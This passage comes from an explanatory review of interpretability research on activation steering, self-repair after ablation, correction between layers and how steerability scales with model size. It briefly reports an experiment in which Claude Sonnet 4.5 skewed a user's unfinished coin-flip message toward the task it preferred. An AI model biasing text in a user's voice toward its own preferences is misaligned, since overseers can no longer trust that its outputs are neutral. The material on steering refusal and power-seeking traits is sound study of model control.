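where b is the lead that training gave the default, e is the evidence for the default in the conversation so far, and s is the push from the vector. This is a simplification that Marks and colleagues don't make themselves. If b is 5, e is 0 and s is 8, the log-odds are −3, and the default has about a 5% chance of appearing. Four ordinary requests, each adding 1 to e, would bring it back to better than even. But the model's own steered answers are part of the conversation too, and each one counts as evidence for the steered character. Whether the default returns depends on which kind of evidence accumulates faster.

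Marks and colleagues also describe an unsteered model that corrected itself. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that the equation was correct, but answered that it was incorrect, then immediately reversed itself and apologised for the confusion. Their best guess is that the model was combining two incompatible ideas of the Assistant, one in which it answers "no" to simple arithmetic questions, perhaps because they look like tricks, and one in which it knows arithmetic. Steered models produce very similar apologies, so an apology alone doesn't show that a suppressed character has re-emerged.

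Another of their experiments is harder to fit into the persona view. They wrote a user's message saying that a coin flip would decide between two tasks, one Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes and one it strongly dislikes, such as writing a script for poisoning a city's water. They stopped the message just before the result and let the model continue it. In this example, heads led to the task the model preferred, and it wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The preference held across 50 versions of the message, which also varied which task went with heads. Before post-training, the model gave each side about a 50% chance.

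The unfinished message belonged to the user, so a model that was simply playing the user should have treated the coin as fair. Instead, the Assistant's preferences affected the user's message. But when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats outside any dialogue format, it continued with the kind of code that surrounds text in a data file. Assistant-like behaviour can therefore extend beyond the Assistant's lines, though it doesn't appear everywhere. Marks and colleagues don't think observations like these do much to settle how completely personas explain a model's behaviour.

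They set out several possible answers. At one extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, on which the model is an alien agent that wears the Assistant as a mask. Like the overlay view, this puts something lasting underneath, but the overlay view puts the Assistant there and treats the steered character as the mask. At the other extreme, the model is like an operating system that runs characters and has no aims of its own, much as Shanahan and colleagues describe. In between is the "router" view, on which training creates a simple mechanism that chooses between personas. A router that kept choosing the Assistant while a vector pushed the other way would look very much like a character resisting, but it would have no personality. One could tell it apart from the overlay view only by finding out how it works.

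### What each view predicts

The persona view can explain almost any behaviour as what the context selected. It becomes testable if a user first sets up a different character and we then check which character returns, as in the test with HAL. The table below leaves out the inert version of the overlay view, which predicts no resistance.

The predictions about long conversations are less certain. An active baseline character could gradually weaken the vector's effect, or the two could balance and leave the effect steady. The compensation view also predicts a steady effect, because each forward pass would offset about the same share of the vector.

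On the persona view, steering towards an irrelevant topic should provoke more correction than steering towards a trait, because a gloomy assistant is a plausible character but hardly any character would answer a question about probability by discussing posture. This may not hold if training has made the default trait unusually firm.

| | Overlay view (active version) | Compensation view | Persona view |
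|---|---|---|---|
| Offsetting across layers | Later layers oppose vectors that change character more than equally strong vectors that don't | Later layers oppose many kinds of vector, with or without assistant training | No special opposition; later layers build the new character from the altered activations |
| Correction within an answer | The model returns to its baseline character, even if the user asked for another | Self-repair alone predicts none; a general habit of correction would respond to any error, steered or not | The model returns to whatever character and task the conversation supports |
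| Persistence over long contexts | The baseline reasserts itself, whatever the conversation contains | The effect of steering stays roughly constant | Steered answers strengthen the new character; ordinary requests favour the default |
| Character traits against topics | Traits resist more than topics | No difference once strength and the later layers' sensitivity to the vector match | Traits resist no more than topics, and perhaps less |

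## How much of an ablated component's effect later layers restore

The compensation view treats resistance to steering as one example of a general tendency of networks to compensate, so it matters how strong that tendency is. Researchers have mostly measured it by ablating a component and comparing the damage with what the component had been contributing. The share of the effect that later layers restore ranges from none to more than all of it, depending on the component, the word the model is predicting and the ablation method. In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues argued that the apparent repair is an influence that was already present before the ablation, not a reaction by later components to the damage.

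### Backup heads and copy suppression

Wang, Variengien and colleagues noticed the effect in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 Small, an early and very small language model, completes the sentence about Anna, Tom and the keys. A few attention heads, which they called name movers, copy the right name to the end of the sentence. When the researchers ablated these heads, other heads in later layers, now known as backup name movers, began copying the name instead. The circuit also contains negative name movers, which lower the score of the right name, and these lowered it less after the ablation.

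In 2023, McDougall and colleagues found that one of these negative heads suppresses whatever word the model is about to predict, which they called copy suppression. Without the name movers, the model predicts "Anna" less strongly, so the head has less to suppress. The damage to GPT-2's answer was smaller than expected because some heads added more to the answer and others subtracted less from it.

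Rushing and Nanda give reasons to doubt that backup heads do nothing until another component is removed. On ordinary text, these heads sometimes copy names when nothing has been ablated. They also start copying names in the Anna and Tom task if an experimenter feeds them the residual stream that the name movers usually read. Rushing and Nanda infer that both groups of heads respond to the same signal, which the earlier heads usually remove before the later ones read it.

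### The Hydra effect in Chinchilla

McGrath and colleagues measured the effect throughout a 32-layer, 7-billion-parameter version of DeepMind's Chinchilla. They began with two measures of a layer's importance. The first is the layer's direct effect on the score of the model's preferred answer. The second is its total effect, which is how far that score falls when they replace the layer's output and run the rest of the network, so it includes everything that changes downstream.

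For most prompts and most layers, removing a layer lowered the score by less than the layer's direct effect, because later layers made up the difference. Without this compensation, one would expect the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a layer takes away whatever it adds to the score and may also break later layers that relied on its output. If a layer adds 3 points directly, removing it should lower the score by at least 3. The two measures were also only weakly related, except in the last layers.

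The experiment measured every layer's direct effect before and after ablating one attention layer. When attention layer 18 was ablated, attention layer 20 contributed much more to the preferred answer, and the other attention layers hardly changed. Many of the late MLP layers, which normally lower the preferred answer's score, lowered it less. In GPT-2, too, one part of the network adds more after an ablation and another subtracts less.

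McGrath and colleagues then repeated this for every layer on all 1,209 prompts in their dataset. For each ablation, they added up the changes in the direct effects of all the later layers and compared the sum with the direct effect of the ablated layer. The relationship was strongest for attention layer 23, where a straight line accounted for 92% of the variance. The 92% measures how predictable the compensation was, not how much of the loss it restored. Past layer 13 the slope was always below one, so later layers restored less than the ablation removed. They estimate that about 70% is restored in the middle layers, where the effect is strongest.

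The kind of compensation also changed with depth. After early layers were ablated, much of the compensation came from attention layers. By layer 23, almost all of it came from MLP layers suppressing the answer less. So at the depth where compensation was most predictable, hardly any of it came from one part of the network taking over another's function.

### Single heads on ordinary text

Whole layers are large things to remove, and prompts about athletes are a narrow kind of text. Rushing and Nanda therefore ablated individual attention heads on a broad sample of training text. They define self-repair as the part of the expected damage that fails to appear:

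self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Δlogit is the change in the correct next token's score, or logit, and ΔDE is again the change in the ablated head's direct effect. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's score. Replacing its output with its output on unrelated text reduces that contribution to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the score falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3, and 60% of the expected loss hasn't happened. If the score falls by 0.8 instead, the formula gives −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this breakage, because later components now do worse than before.

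On average, later components restored only part of a head's effect. Most heads matter only on a small fraction of tokens, so Rushing and Nanda focused on the 2% of tokens where each head had its largest direct effect. Even for a single head, the amount of repair varied widely between tokens. On some tokens later components restored almost nothing, and on others the correct token's score rose after the ablation. For some heads, they found no clear relationship between the direct effect and the fall in the score. Ablating something smaller than a layer did not give the cleaner results they had hoped for. They reject any simple rule such as "late heads recover 70% of their effect", which is a good reason not to apply the figure from Chinchilla to other models.

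Part of this repair is rescaling, which enlarges the remaining scores when an ablation shortens the residual stream. What matters for the model's choice of word is the gap between tokens, and Rushing and Nanda work out how much one token gains on another:

(S/S′ − 1) × (logit of A − logit of B)

If the ratio S/S′ of the old scaling factor to the new one is 1.02 and token A leads token B by 10, A's lead grows by 0.02 × 10 = 0.2. This is large enough to matter, because they count a head's direct effect as significant above 1 and find that it rarely reaches 4. For a head with a direct effect of 1, this 2% change in scale would cancel a fifth of the loss from ablating it.

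The clearest demonstration comes from a head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, a small model. Each layer's attention and MLP run in parallel in this model, so no head or MLP comes after this one, and only the rescaling can offset its removal. When Rushing and Nanda set the head's output to zero, the correct token's score sometimes rose, even though the head had been raising it. The amount of rescaling also depends on the type of ablation. For another head in the same model, the ratio was above 1 on about 91% of tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, about 99% when they replaced it with its average output, and every token when they replaced it with zero.

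Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling accounts for about 30%, but they call this a directional metric and don't claim it is precise. For each head, they took the 2% of tokens on which it mattered most, divided the repair from rescaling by the head's direct effect on each token, and cut off values below 0% or above 100%. The result is a share of the head's direct effect, although elsewhere in the paper they describe it as a share of the self-repair.

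They traced another part of the repair to individual neurons in the MLP layers. Suppose an early component adds x to a token's score, and a later neuron responds to that output by subtracting 0.7x, for a net gain of 0.3x. If an experimenter removes the early component, the neuron stops subtracting, so the score falls by only 0.3x and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. They call the neuron's usual behaviour erasure and its disappearance anti-erasure.

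Self-repair seems to be common, and on any one token a few neurons do much of it. The last MLP layer of Llama-7B has 11,008 neurons. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a head just before it, the neuron that repaired most restored 10% of the head's direct effect on more than 40% of the tokens they examined. But the neurons involved differ from text to text. In Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the top ten repairers on more than 16% of tokens. About 40% of the last layer's neurons also changed slightly, in ways that largely cancelled out. Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair is unlikely to have a single clear mechanism.

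### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad and colleagues think it does have one. Their argument starts from a weakness in ablation, which measures a later component only twice, once in the intact network and once after the removal. If the component's contribution was −0.7 before and 0 after, it might have switched when the signal disappeared, or it might have changed in proportion to the signal all along. Two measurements can't distinguish these possibilities, but turning the signal down gradually can.

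They did this with judgements of whether statements are true, a task with two opposite answers. They made a false partner for each true statement by changing one detail, and kept only the pairs in which the model judged both statements correctly, which left 478 to 598 pairs for each of four models. In each model they identified one or two neurons, the core, that account for much of the verdict. Setting these neurons to the values they take on the other statement in the pair removed 53% to 57% of the gap between the scores for the right and wrong answers.

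They could set a core neuron to any value between its two natural ones, or beyond them. They describe each setting with a dose λ:

a(λ) = m − (λ/2)Δ

Here a is the neuron's activation, m is the midpoint between its activations on the two statements, and Δ is its activation on the partner statement minus its activation on the current one. A dose of +1 leaves the activation unchanged. A dose of 0 sets it to the midpoint, where it carries no information about which statement the model is reading. A dose of −1 sets it to the value it would have on the opposite statement, and doses below −1 push it past that value, as strong steering does.

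Every ordinary ablation gives some dose on this scale, but the experimenter doesn't choose it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 3. Setting the neuron to zero gives a dose of −1.5 on the true statement, which more than reverses its signal. On the false statement it gives a dose of +1.5, which makes the signal stronger than normal. Treating both as "removing the neuron" averages two different experiments. Replacing the activation with its average gives a dose near 0 across a balanced set of statements, but not for every pair. When the neuron's two natural values are close together, even a small gap between the average and the midpoint produces a large dose.

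They then measured what later components contributed at each dose. For each one, they swapped its activation for the one it has on the partner statement, with the core neurons there set to the mirrored dose, and recorded how much of the verdict's lead this destroyed. They called this amount E. It is positive if the component supports the correct verdict and negative if it works against it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose that

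E = own + γλ

where "own" is what the component contributes when the core carries no signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to the core. If γ is negative, the component is a counterweight, whose support for the verdict rises as the core's signal falls. If γ is positive, it passes the core's signal on, and they call it a relay.

Ahmad and colleagues picked the later components from the weights alone, before trying any doses, choosing those that raise or lower the scores of words such as "true", "wrong" or "lie". Of the 81 listed components that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays. Their abstract describes the 68 as following the law, but this count is based on a test of whether the slope differed from zero, not whether the response was linear.

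### One neuron, with its doses

One example is neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma-2-9B-it, an instruction-tuned open model from Google. Its output raises the scores of words like "wrong". Ahmad and colleagues report that it goes from −2.1 to +3.9 as they dose the core, but the second number comes from a dose of −7, far outside the range where they claim the law holds. The table gives the measured values and what their fitted line predicts for both classes of statement together.

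| Dose λ | E on true statements | E on false statements | Both | Line's prediction for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (intact) | −1.42 | −0.72 | −2.14 | −1.89 |
| −1 (core fully swapped) | +0.47 | +0.61 | +1.09 | +1.02 |
| −3 | +1.06 | +2.20 | +3.26 | +3.93 |
| −7 | +1.22 | +2.73 | +3.94 | +9.75 |

Within the natural range, the neuron's contribution runs from −2.14 to +1.09. For each class of statement, the fitted line has a slope of −0.73, so reducing the core's signal from full strength to 0 raises the contribution by about that much. At 0, the line still puts the contribution slightly below zero for both classes. The neuron begins to support the verdict only when the core carries some signal for the opposite answer. The line is a fair summary within this range, though it misses the intact value on true statements by about 0.36. At −7 it predicts more than twice the measured contribution,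 because the neuron's response has levelled off.

In a sample of 50 pairs at a dose of −1, the neuron alone restored 17% of what the verdict lost in the swap on true statements and 25% on false ones. The equivalent neuron in Llama-3-8B restored far less, and overriding it reduced the model's remaining lead on true statements by less than 2%. In Qwen2.5-7B, the strongest counterweight still opposed the verdict at this dose. Rescaling can't explain the reversal in Gemma, because multiplying a contribution by a positive number can't change its sign.

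### How well the law predicts

To test the line, Ahmad and colleagues fitted it at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then ran new measurements at +½ and −½. It predicted these with an R² between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing each component's average. But the new doses lie between the old ones, where almost any smooth curve would predict well. Straight segments joining neighbouring measurements had about a quarter of the line's squared error on the same points, and a parabola had about a sixth, so the response bends a little even within the natural range.

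The argument against "repair" requires only a gradual response, not an exactly straight line. A component that stayed idle until the signal fell below some threshold would show a quite different pattern. The five doses show no sign of a threshold, although one between two of them could have gone unnoticed.

The link to the weights supports the same reading. Each component reads certain directions in the residual stream, and the core writes in a certain direction. Later components whose read directions aligned more closely with the core's write direction, as computed from the stored weights alone, tended to have steeper slopes, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. Since this alignment exists with or without an intervention, the coupling must be part of the trained network rather than a product of the ablation. However, alignment only roughly ranks the slopes by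 size and doesn't predict their sign, so it doesn't distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also predicts what a component contributes in the intact model about as well as it predicts the slope.

They also tested whether the response depends on how they disturbed the model. They trained small additions to every layer's output to push the verdict the other way, which is close to steering. Of the 31 components they could compare, 15 came to support the verdict under the swap, under the trained additions, and under both together. The additions reversed both true and false verdicts only in Qwen, so in the other models the components were responding to a disturbance that left the verdict partly or wholly intact.

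Finally, they returned to the name movers in GPT-2 Small, the circuit that gave backup heads their name. Using two name movers as the core, they measured the ten heads in later layers that previous work had assigned to the circuit. Seven of them fitted the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head, which subtracts, had the steepest slope at −0.89, seven times that of the next head. The backup name movers that fitted had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13. Of the other three heads, two hardly responded, and one, a negative name mover, had a curved response that the line couldn't describe.

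### Why lifting an opposing influence looks like repair

In one hypothetical network, the rest of the model gives the correct token a score of 10, a head adds 1, and a later neuron subtracts 0.7, for a total of 10.3. When an experimenter removes the head, the neuron stops subtracting, and the score falls to 10. A second network has no such neuron, but it has a backup head that does nothing as long as the first head works. Its score starts at 11. When the experimenter removes the first head, the backup adds 0.7, and the score falls to 10.7.

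In both networks, removing a head that had been adding 1 to the score lowers it by only 0.3, so the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7 for each. Only the second network replaces any of the lost contribution. In the first, the neuron had already been cancelling most of the head's contribution, so removing the head had little net effect. McGrath and colleagues drew the same contrast with two toy functions, one for erasure and one for self-repair, and thought that Chinchilla showed both.

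The later component's behavior before the ablation distinguishes the networks. In Ahmad and colleagues' data, most counterweights work against the verdict in the intact model, as in the first network, but a few don't. By the fitted line, one direction in an attention head in layer 22 of Mistral-7B adds about 0.22 per class to the correct verdict when the core is intact, and about 0.39 when the core is fully swapped. They count it as a counterweight because its slope is negative, but its change isn't a release of opposition, since it already supports the answer in the intact model. Its support grows as the core's support goes away, which is close to what people originally meant by backup. Attention layer 20 in Chinchilla may be like this too, but nobody has measured it at intermediate doses.

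The evidence therefore doesn't establish that self-repair has a single mechanism. The law covers any component that responds gradually, including one that takes over the ablated component's function. It conflicts with the idea that components act only after damage, and the evidence against that idea is good, at least for the components tested.

Ahmad and colleagues measured only one kind of answer, true or false, at one token, and one circuit in GPT-2. They say it remains open whether the law holds when a model generates text. They chose components whose output has an obvious connection to truth or falsity, so the ratio of 52 counterweights to 16 relays is weak evidence about networks as a whole. They didn't work out how much of the total self-repair comes from their counterweights. The law also holds only within the natural range of activations, and steering vectors are often strong enough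 to push activations outside it.

### What "repair" should mean

"Self-repair" is a useful name for a gap between two measurements. The gap is real, and it affects how we interpret ablations. If removing a component does little damage, that doesn't show the component did little, because later layers may have compensated for its loss. McGrath and colleagues ask whether we should attribute an answer to the layer that produced it in the intact model or to the parts that would have produced it without that layer. There may be no single correct choice.

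None of the steps described above requires the network to detect damage and respond to it, although the word "repair" suggests that it does. Rescaling follows from a division that the model performs on every token. Erasing neurons and the copy-suppression head do the same thing with or without an ablation. Rushing and Nanda say they first assumed that models were repairing themselves on purpose, but became more cautious after finding the effect of rescaling. A backup that acted only after a component had failed would be much closer to repair in the ordinary sense, but the early candidates in GPT-2 turned out to be active on ordinary text as well.

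The Gemma neuron weakens the core's signal whatever its source, and it works against the model's own correct answers even when nobody is intervening. It is therefore unlikely to be a mechanism for preserving baseline behaviour. A component like this would also resist a steering vector, without any mechanism having detected that the vector came from outside the model. An observer who saw later layers counteract the vector might mistake this for the model protecting its usual behaviour.

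Ahmad and colleagues also compared the instruction-tuned models with their base versions. The compensating components they identified generally had larger effects in the tuned models, but the verdicts those components acted on were larger too. The components restored a larger share of what the swap removed in the base models, at 22% to 27% in Qwen (9% or 10% after tuning), 24% or 25% in Mistral (8% to 11% after tuning), and 11% to 13% in Gemma (6% to 9% after tuning). For this task, there is no sign that instruction tuning made the models proportionally better at compensating.

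Judging whether a statement is true is not a character trait, and none of these experiments tested whether traits such as cheerfulness or honesty have counterweights. The dose method could test this if an experimenter found the components that carry a trait, turned them up and down in a tuned model and in its base version, and compared the slopes. Steeper counterweight slopes in the tuned model for the assistant's traits, but not for neutral subjects, would be some evidence for the active version of the overlay view.

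## Whether later layers cancel a steering vector

Unlike ablation, which removes something from the residual stream, steering adds something to it. For most steering directions, nobody has looked for components in later layers that counteract them. To learn what usually happens to an added vector, researchers have to perturb the residual stream and measure what later layers write to it.

### Neighbouring layers write against each other

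Neighbouring layers tend to partly oppose each other even without steering. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the cosine similarity between each pair of layers' total outputs to the residual stream (attention plus MLP) on about 100,000 tokens of text. Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. If layers only added to each other's output, the similarities should be zero or above. Neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2, and layers further apart showed no such opposition.

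If two neighbouring layers write vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second layer undoes a fifth of the first layer's write, while most of its own write is in other directions. That is far from zero for vectors with thousands of dimensions, because unrelated ones have cosines very close to zero. When Patrawala and colleagues compared neighbouring layers on different tokens, where the layers can't be reacting to each other, the cosines had a mean of almost exactly zero and a standard deviation of 0.033.

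The effect appeared in five of the seven model families examined (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), mostly in the first two-thirds of the layers. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models lack it, possibly because their designs include dropout. Researchers first saw backup heads in GPT-2, so a network can make up for missing heads without this kind of correction between neighbours. The two effects probably have partly separate causes.

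Models learn the correction early in training. In versions of OLMo 7B saved during training, there was no consistent sign of it 5% of the way through, but it had appeared by 21% and strengthened until pretraining ended. Because it appears during pretraining, an assistant persona can't be its source. It occurs most often on digits, dates, line breaks and punctuation. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break triggers about 12 corrections between neighbouring layers on average, compared with fewer than 8 for the word "sustainability". Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer produces several readings of an ambiguous token and the next layer, which can use the context again, removes the wrong ones. They didn't test this idea, but it would explain why the tokens that depend most on context get the most correction.

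### What one layer does to a push

Patrawala and colleagues also scaled a layer's write from zero to double its natural size and measured the next layer's write. The next layer's opposition grew almost linearly with the scale. When they removed the write, the next layer sometimes wrote in its direction, most strongly in the early layers, and so made up some of the loss. Ahmad and colleagues saw the same pattern in counterweights, and it has the same limit here, because the opposition weakens once the write becomes very large (more than twice its natural size according to the main text, more than three times according to an appendix). The curves plot cosines, which measure only direction, so they don't show how much of the enlarged write the next layer removed.

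A finer test used the layer's Jacobian, a matrix J that gives the layer's response to any small change in its input. If the input changes by Δ, the layer's write changes by about JΔ, and both changes end up in the stream. For certain directions, the response along the push is a fixed multiple of the push. That multiple is the direction's eigenvalue, λ:

push after the layer ≈ Δ + λΔ = (1 + λ)Δ

Take a push of length 1. If λ is −1, the layer writes an equal and opposite amount and nothing is left. If λ is 0.5, the layer adds another 0.5 and the push grows to 1.5. If λ is 0, the push goes through unchanged. Real pushes mix many directions. One with 2 units along a direction of the first sort and 2 units along a direction of the second would come out with 0 and 3. Its length would hardly change, from 2.8 to 3, but it would point somewhere else. (Patrawala and colleagues average J with its transpose,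 which leaves out whatever the layer writes sideways to the push.)

They examined 50 cases in which a layer opposed its neighbour, focusing on the 50 directions in which the earlier layer wrote most strongly, which together account for at least 15% of the variance of its write. The eigenvalues clustered around −1 and 0.5, whereas in 50 cases without opposition they clustered around 0. So a correcting layer removes some directions almost completely and strengthens others, rather than weakening them all slightly. About 3,000 of the 4,096 eigenvalues were negative, so most directions are weakened to some degree.

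### A conjecture about strong vectors

Patrawala and colleagues suggest that steering takes strong vectors because a vector has no effect until it exceeds what the next layers can correct. They cite 2024 work by Templeton and co-authors at Anthropic, who had to amplify some internal features to as much as ten times their highest natural value. Patrawala and colleagues didn't steer a model to test this conjecture.

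Later layers may not correct a steering vector the way they correct the previous layer's write. The Jacobian predicts a layer's response to within about 5% only when the push is less than a tenth as large as the previous layer's write, and steering vectors are often far larger. The correction also acts on what the previous layer has just written, whereas a steering vector usually comes from differences in the whole residual stream. According to Patrawala and colleagues, much of that stream is content that earlier corrections left in place, so the next layer might leave much of such a vector unchanged.

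A direct test would be to steer along some directions with eigenvalues near −1 and others with eigenvalues near 0, and see whether those near −1 need a much stronger vector. They propose something close to this as future work.

### Where the vector goes

*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) injected a vector and measured how far the residual stream differed from normal along the injected direction at later layers. The difference decayed exponentially from layer to layer, and the stream as a whole moved back towards its unsteered state. The paper gives this decay as one reason why vectors added late in the network have little effect. This explanation can't be right as it stands, because a late vector passes through fewer layers than an early one and should fade less. The paper's other reason, that few layers remain to make use of a late vector, is more convincing.

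*Subliminal Clocks* (2026) found something similar in a diffusion language model, which produces text by refining a whole passage over many steps. The experiment pushed on the model's internal signal for how far the refinement had progressed. After a push at layer 6, the signal was nearly back to normal by the final blocks, but the most extreme pushes left a lasting difference. *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (2026) disturbed layer 2 and measured the residual stream just before the end of the model. It describes how small pushes near the input often do very little, an effect that is stronger in some directions than in others.

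A vector that fades along its original direction may still be having an effect in another form. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), the change caused by an early steering vector soon became almost perpendicular to the steering vectors for later layers. In *Steering Awareness* (2025), the changes caused by 18 concept vectors moved steadily closer, between layers 28 and 41, to one shared direction linked to detecting injected vectors. Tracking only the original vector in these models could lead an experimenter to mistake a changed effect for a cancelled one.

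Not all networks absorb disturbances. *Sensitivity, Causality, and Repair Dissociate* (2026) altered the input text of five models in six ways and measured how much of the resulting difference had disappeared by the last layer. The reduction was 34% to 60% in Phi-3.5 and 21% to 51% in Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3, Mistral and Qwen2.5-7B it was at most 5%, except when words were swapped for others that sound alike. These results fit badly with the idea that neighbouring layers' corrections add up to a return to baseline. Phi-3.5 recovered the most, although Patrawala and colleagues found no such correction in the Phi family, and the three models that hardly recovered belong to families that have it. The comparison is rough, because altered words are not steering vectors and carrying a changed word forward may be correct behaviour.

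### Adding a vector and taking it out again

A steering vector can stop mattering because later layers cancel it. It may also stop mattering because it has already triggered a change in the first few layers, such as an internal state for the new task, and is no longer needed. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* tested this second possibility by adding a vector at an early layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one.

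Suppose an experimenter adds 10 units of a steering vector v at block 8 and subtracts 10 at block 15. If the layers in between have cancelled none of it, the subtraction removes it exactly and leaves only what those layers added in response. If they have cancelled 3 units, the subtraction leaves −3 units of v, a small push in the opposite direction. In either case, the answer should stay steered if those layers have already built a state that produces the new behaviour.

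The vectors came from word tasks, such as turning verbs into the past tense or translating English into Spanish. Each prompt gave ten worked examples with the answers shuffled, so the examples no longer showed the task. A vector was then used to try to restore the task. It was built by averaging the outputs of the attention heads that helped most on prompts with correctly matched answers. Eight vectors were built for each of two models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and the seven per model that clearly worked were kept.

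In all fourteen cases, much of the task-specific effect survived only if the subtraction came late, at blocks 22 to 24 of Qwen's 28 or 18 to 25 of Llama's 32. Comparison vectors also began to affect the answer, from blocks 9 to 15 in Qwen and 8 to 10 in Llama, so an effect that survives a late subtraction needn't come from a task state. (The paper describes the two sets of depths as similar, which its numbers don't bear out.)

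Within a single pass, then, the effect of these vectors mostly lasted only as long as they were applied. This fits the inert version of the overlay view. It doesn't support the active version, because the experimenter, not the network, removed the vector. It also counts slightly against the persona view, on which later layers should build something new from the altered activations.

But the tasks were lexical, with answers about a word long, and the vector acted at the last token of the prompt. A gloominess vector applied over 300 tokens also leaves gloomy sentences in the context. Nobody seems to have run the subtraction test on a character trait.

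The same paper shows that a network can take up an edited state when it has a place to store it. It fine-tuned a Qwen model on a puzzle whose state includes a hidden bit that depends on the order of the moves, and taught it to write out the state after every move. Then it flipped the bit in the activations at one token without changing the written text. The model applied the next move to the altered state 80% of the time in one version of the puzzle and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% for random edits of the same kind. In the second version, the altered state mostly persisted through the next three moves when the model wrote its own trace. So a brief edit can have a lasting effect. The word-task vectors didn't have one, perhaps because the models had no comparable slot for "the task is now Spanish".

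The paper also bears on how strong a vector has to be. In the two settings it studied most closely, the vectors were 77 times (Qwen) and 26 times (Llama) as long as the change that a matched prompt makes at the same place. At that strength, they had 54% and 82% of the effect of replacing the activations at every later layer with those from the matched prompt. Shrunk to the natural size, they had less than 2%. The conjecture about overcoming correction would predict this, but so would a vector that acts through some route the model doesn't normally use. Copying in the matched prompt's activation at one layer also did almost nothing, but the rest of the shuffled prompt was still in the context, and later layers could still read from it.

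### Larger models and weaker steering

If later layers push back, a network with more of them might push back harder. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, tested the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They gave each model two-choice questions in which one answer refuses a dangerous request, added or subtracted a refusal vector at one layer at a time, and recorded the largest change in the answers. The effect shrank as the models grew, and they fitted it with

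y = 0.081 + 2.4 × e^(−0.42x)

where y is the peak effect and x the number of parameters, evidently in billions. The curve gives about 0.21 for the smallest model, 0.09 for the middle one and 0.08 for the largest. Nearly the whole decline comes between 7 and 13 billion parameters, and the next fivefold increase costs almost nothing. A curve with three adjustable constants can also pass through almost any three falling points. It is hard to see a scaling law in this.

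Ali and colleagues suspect that the extra computation in larger models "drowns out" the vector, but they didn't look at what the later layers wrote. Nor did they try stronger vectors, which they left to future work. That matters because the same nominal strength can be a different push in different models. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures strength against the typical length of the stream:

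η = |α| × m / r

Here m is the length of the vector before scaling and r is the average length of the unsteered stream at that layer. With α at 1, a vector of length 10 is 20% as long as a stream of length 50 and 5% as long as one of length 200. Raj's models are all of similar size, so the paper doesn't show whether streams are longer in bigger models, but r does vary with depth and architecture.

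Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) varied the steering strength in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, which shares an author with Ali and colleagues' paper. They steered Llama 3 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters towards traits such as honesty, agreeableness and an inclination to seek power. Steering worked in the intended direction up to a strength of +2 in the smaller model and +6 in the larger one, and both reached the same peak. The larger model's curve looked like the smaller one's stretched sideways, so an experimenter who tried only one modest strength would find the larger model harder to steer.

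The larger model also stayed coherent at strengths that made the smaller one incoherent. But on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, steering at a strength of +2 with vectors built from 89 examples lowered the 70-billion-parameter model's score by about 8% and raised the 8-billion-parameter model's by about 4%. Hao and colleagues base their claim that larger models resist damage from steering on the coherence ratings.

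*Steering Might Stop Working Soon*, an informal 2026 post about Google's Gemma 3 models, reports results that a stretched curve can't explain. It describes attempts to steer models of different sizes into answering "owl" when asked what type of bird a caracara is (it's a falcon). At each strength, the models were also given five simple Python problems. The useful range of strengths, where a model gives the wrong answer but can still code, narrowed as the models grew, and the largest ones became incoherent before they ever gave the wrong answer. Both measurements come from the same model at the same strengths, so the length of its residual-stream vectors doesn't affect the comparison.

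The vector itself may have been poor, though. It was the difference between the model's activations at "owl" and at "hawk" in a sentence about the caracara, so it separated two wrong answers and was not aimed at "falcon". Two further questions, on a capital city and a planet, used the right answer as the contrast, and the range still narrowed with size in the three smaller models the author tested. But three questions are very few, and all were about facts. In the comments, the author suspects that larger models store facts more redundantly, across more layers, which makes them harder to override. This would be real resistance of the kind proposed in the compensation view, but to changes in what a model knows. The author also gives "I'm not very good at steering" as a possible explanation. One commenter reported that another method, which steers through the weights, showed no clear barrier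 in Gemma 3 models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

Steering results depend a great deal on the target. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (2025) tested 50 behaviours and found that the effect varied widely between kinds of behaviour, so neither refusal nor bird facts can stand in for steering in general. With other targets, size can even help:

- *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) steered which software tool a model picks, also in Gemma 3. The versions with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters all switched at a strength of about 0.7. The 1-billion version needed about 1.0, and the smallest never switched.
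- *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) compared Pythia models, which have had no assistant training. The number of concepts that steering could influence rose from 5 of 23 in the smallest model to 9 in the largest, and the average effect grew about 3.4 times.
- *Look Before You Steer* (2026) steered refusal in two Gemma 2 models along directions that an automatic method had extracted from their activations. At layer 20 of the 2-billion model, 88 of 100 directions reached the target effect within the strengths it tried. At layer 36 of the 9-billion model, only 54 did. Yet at the same layer number, the larger model responded more readily.

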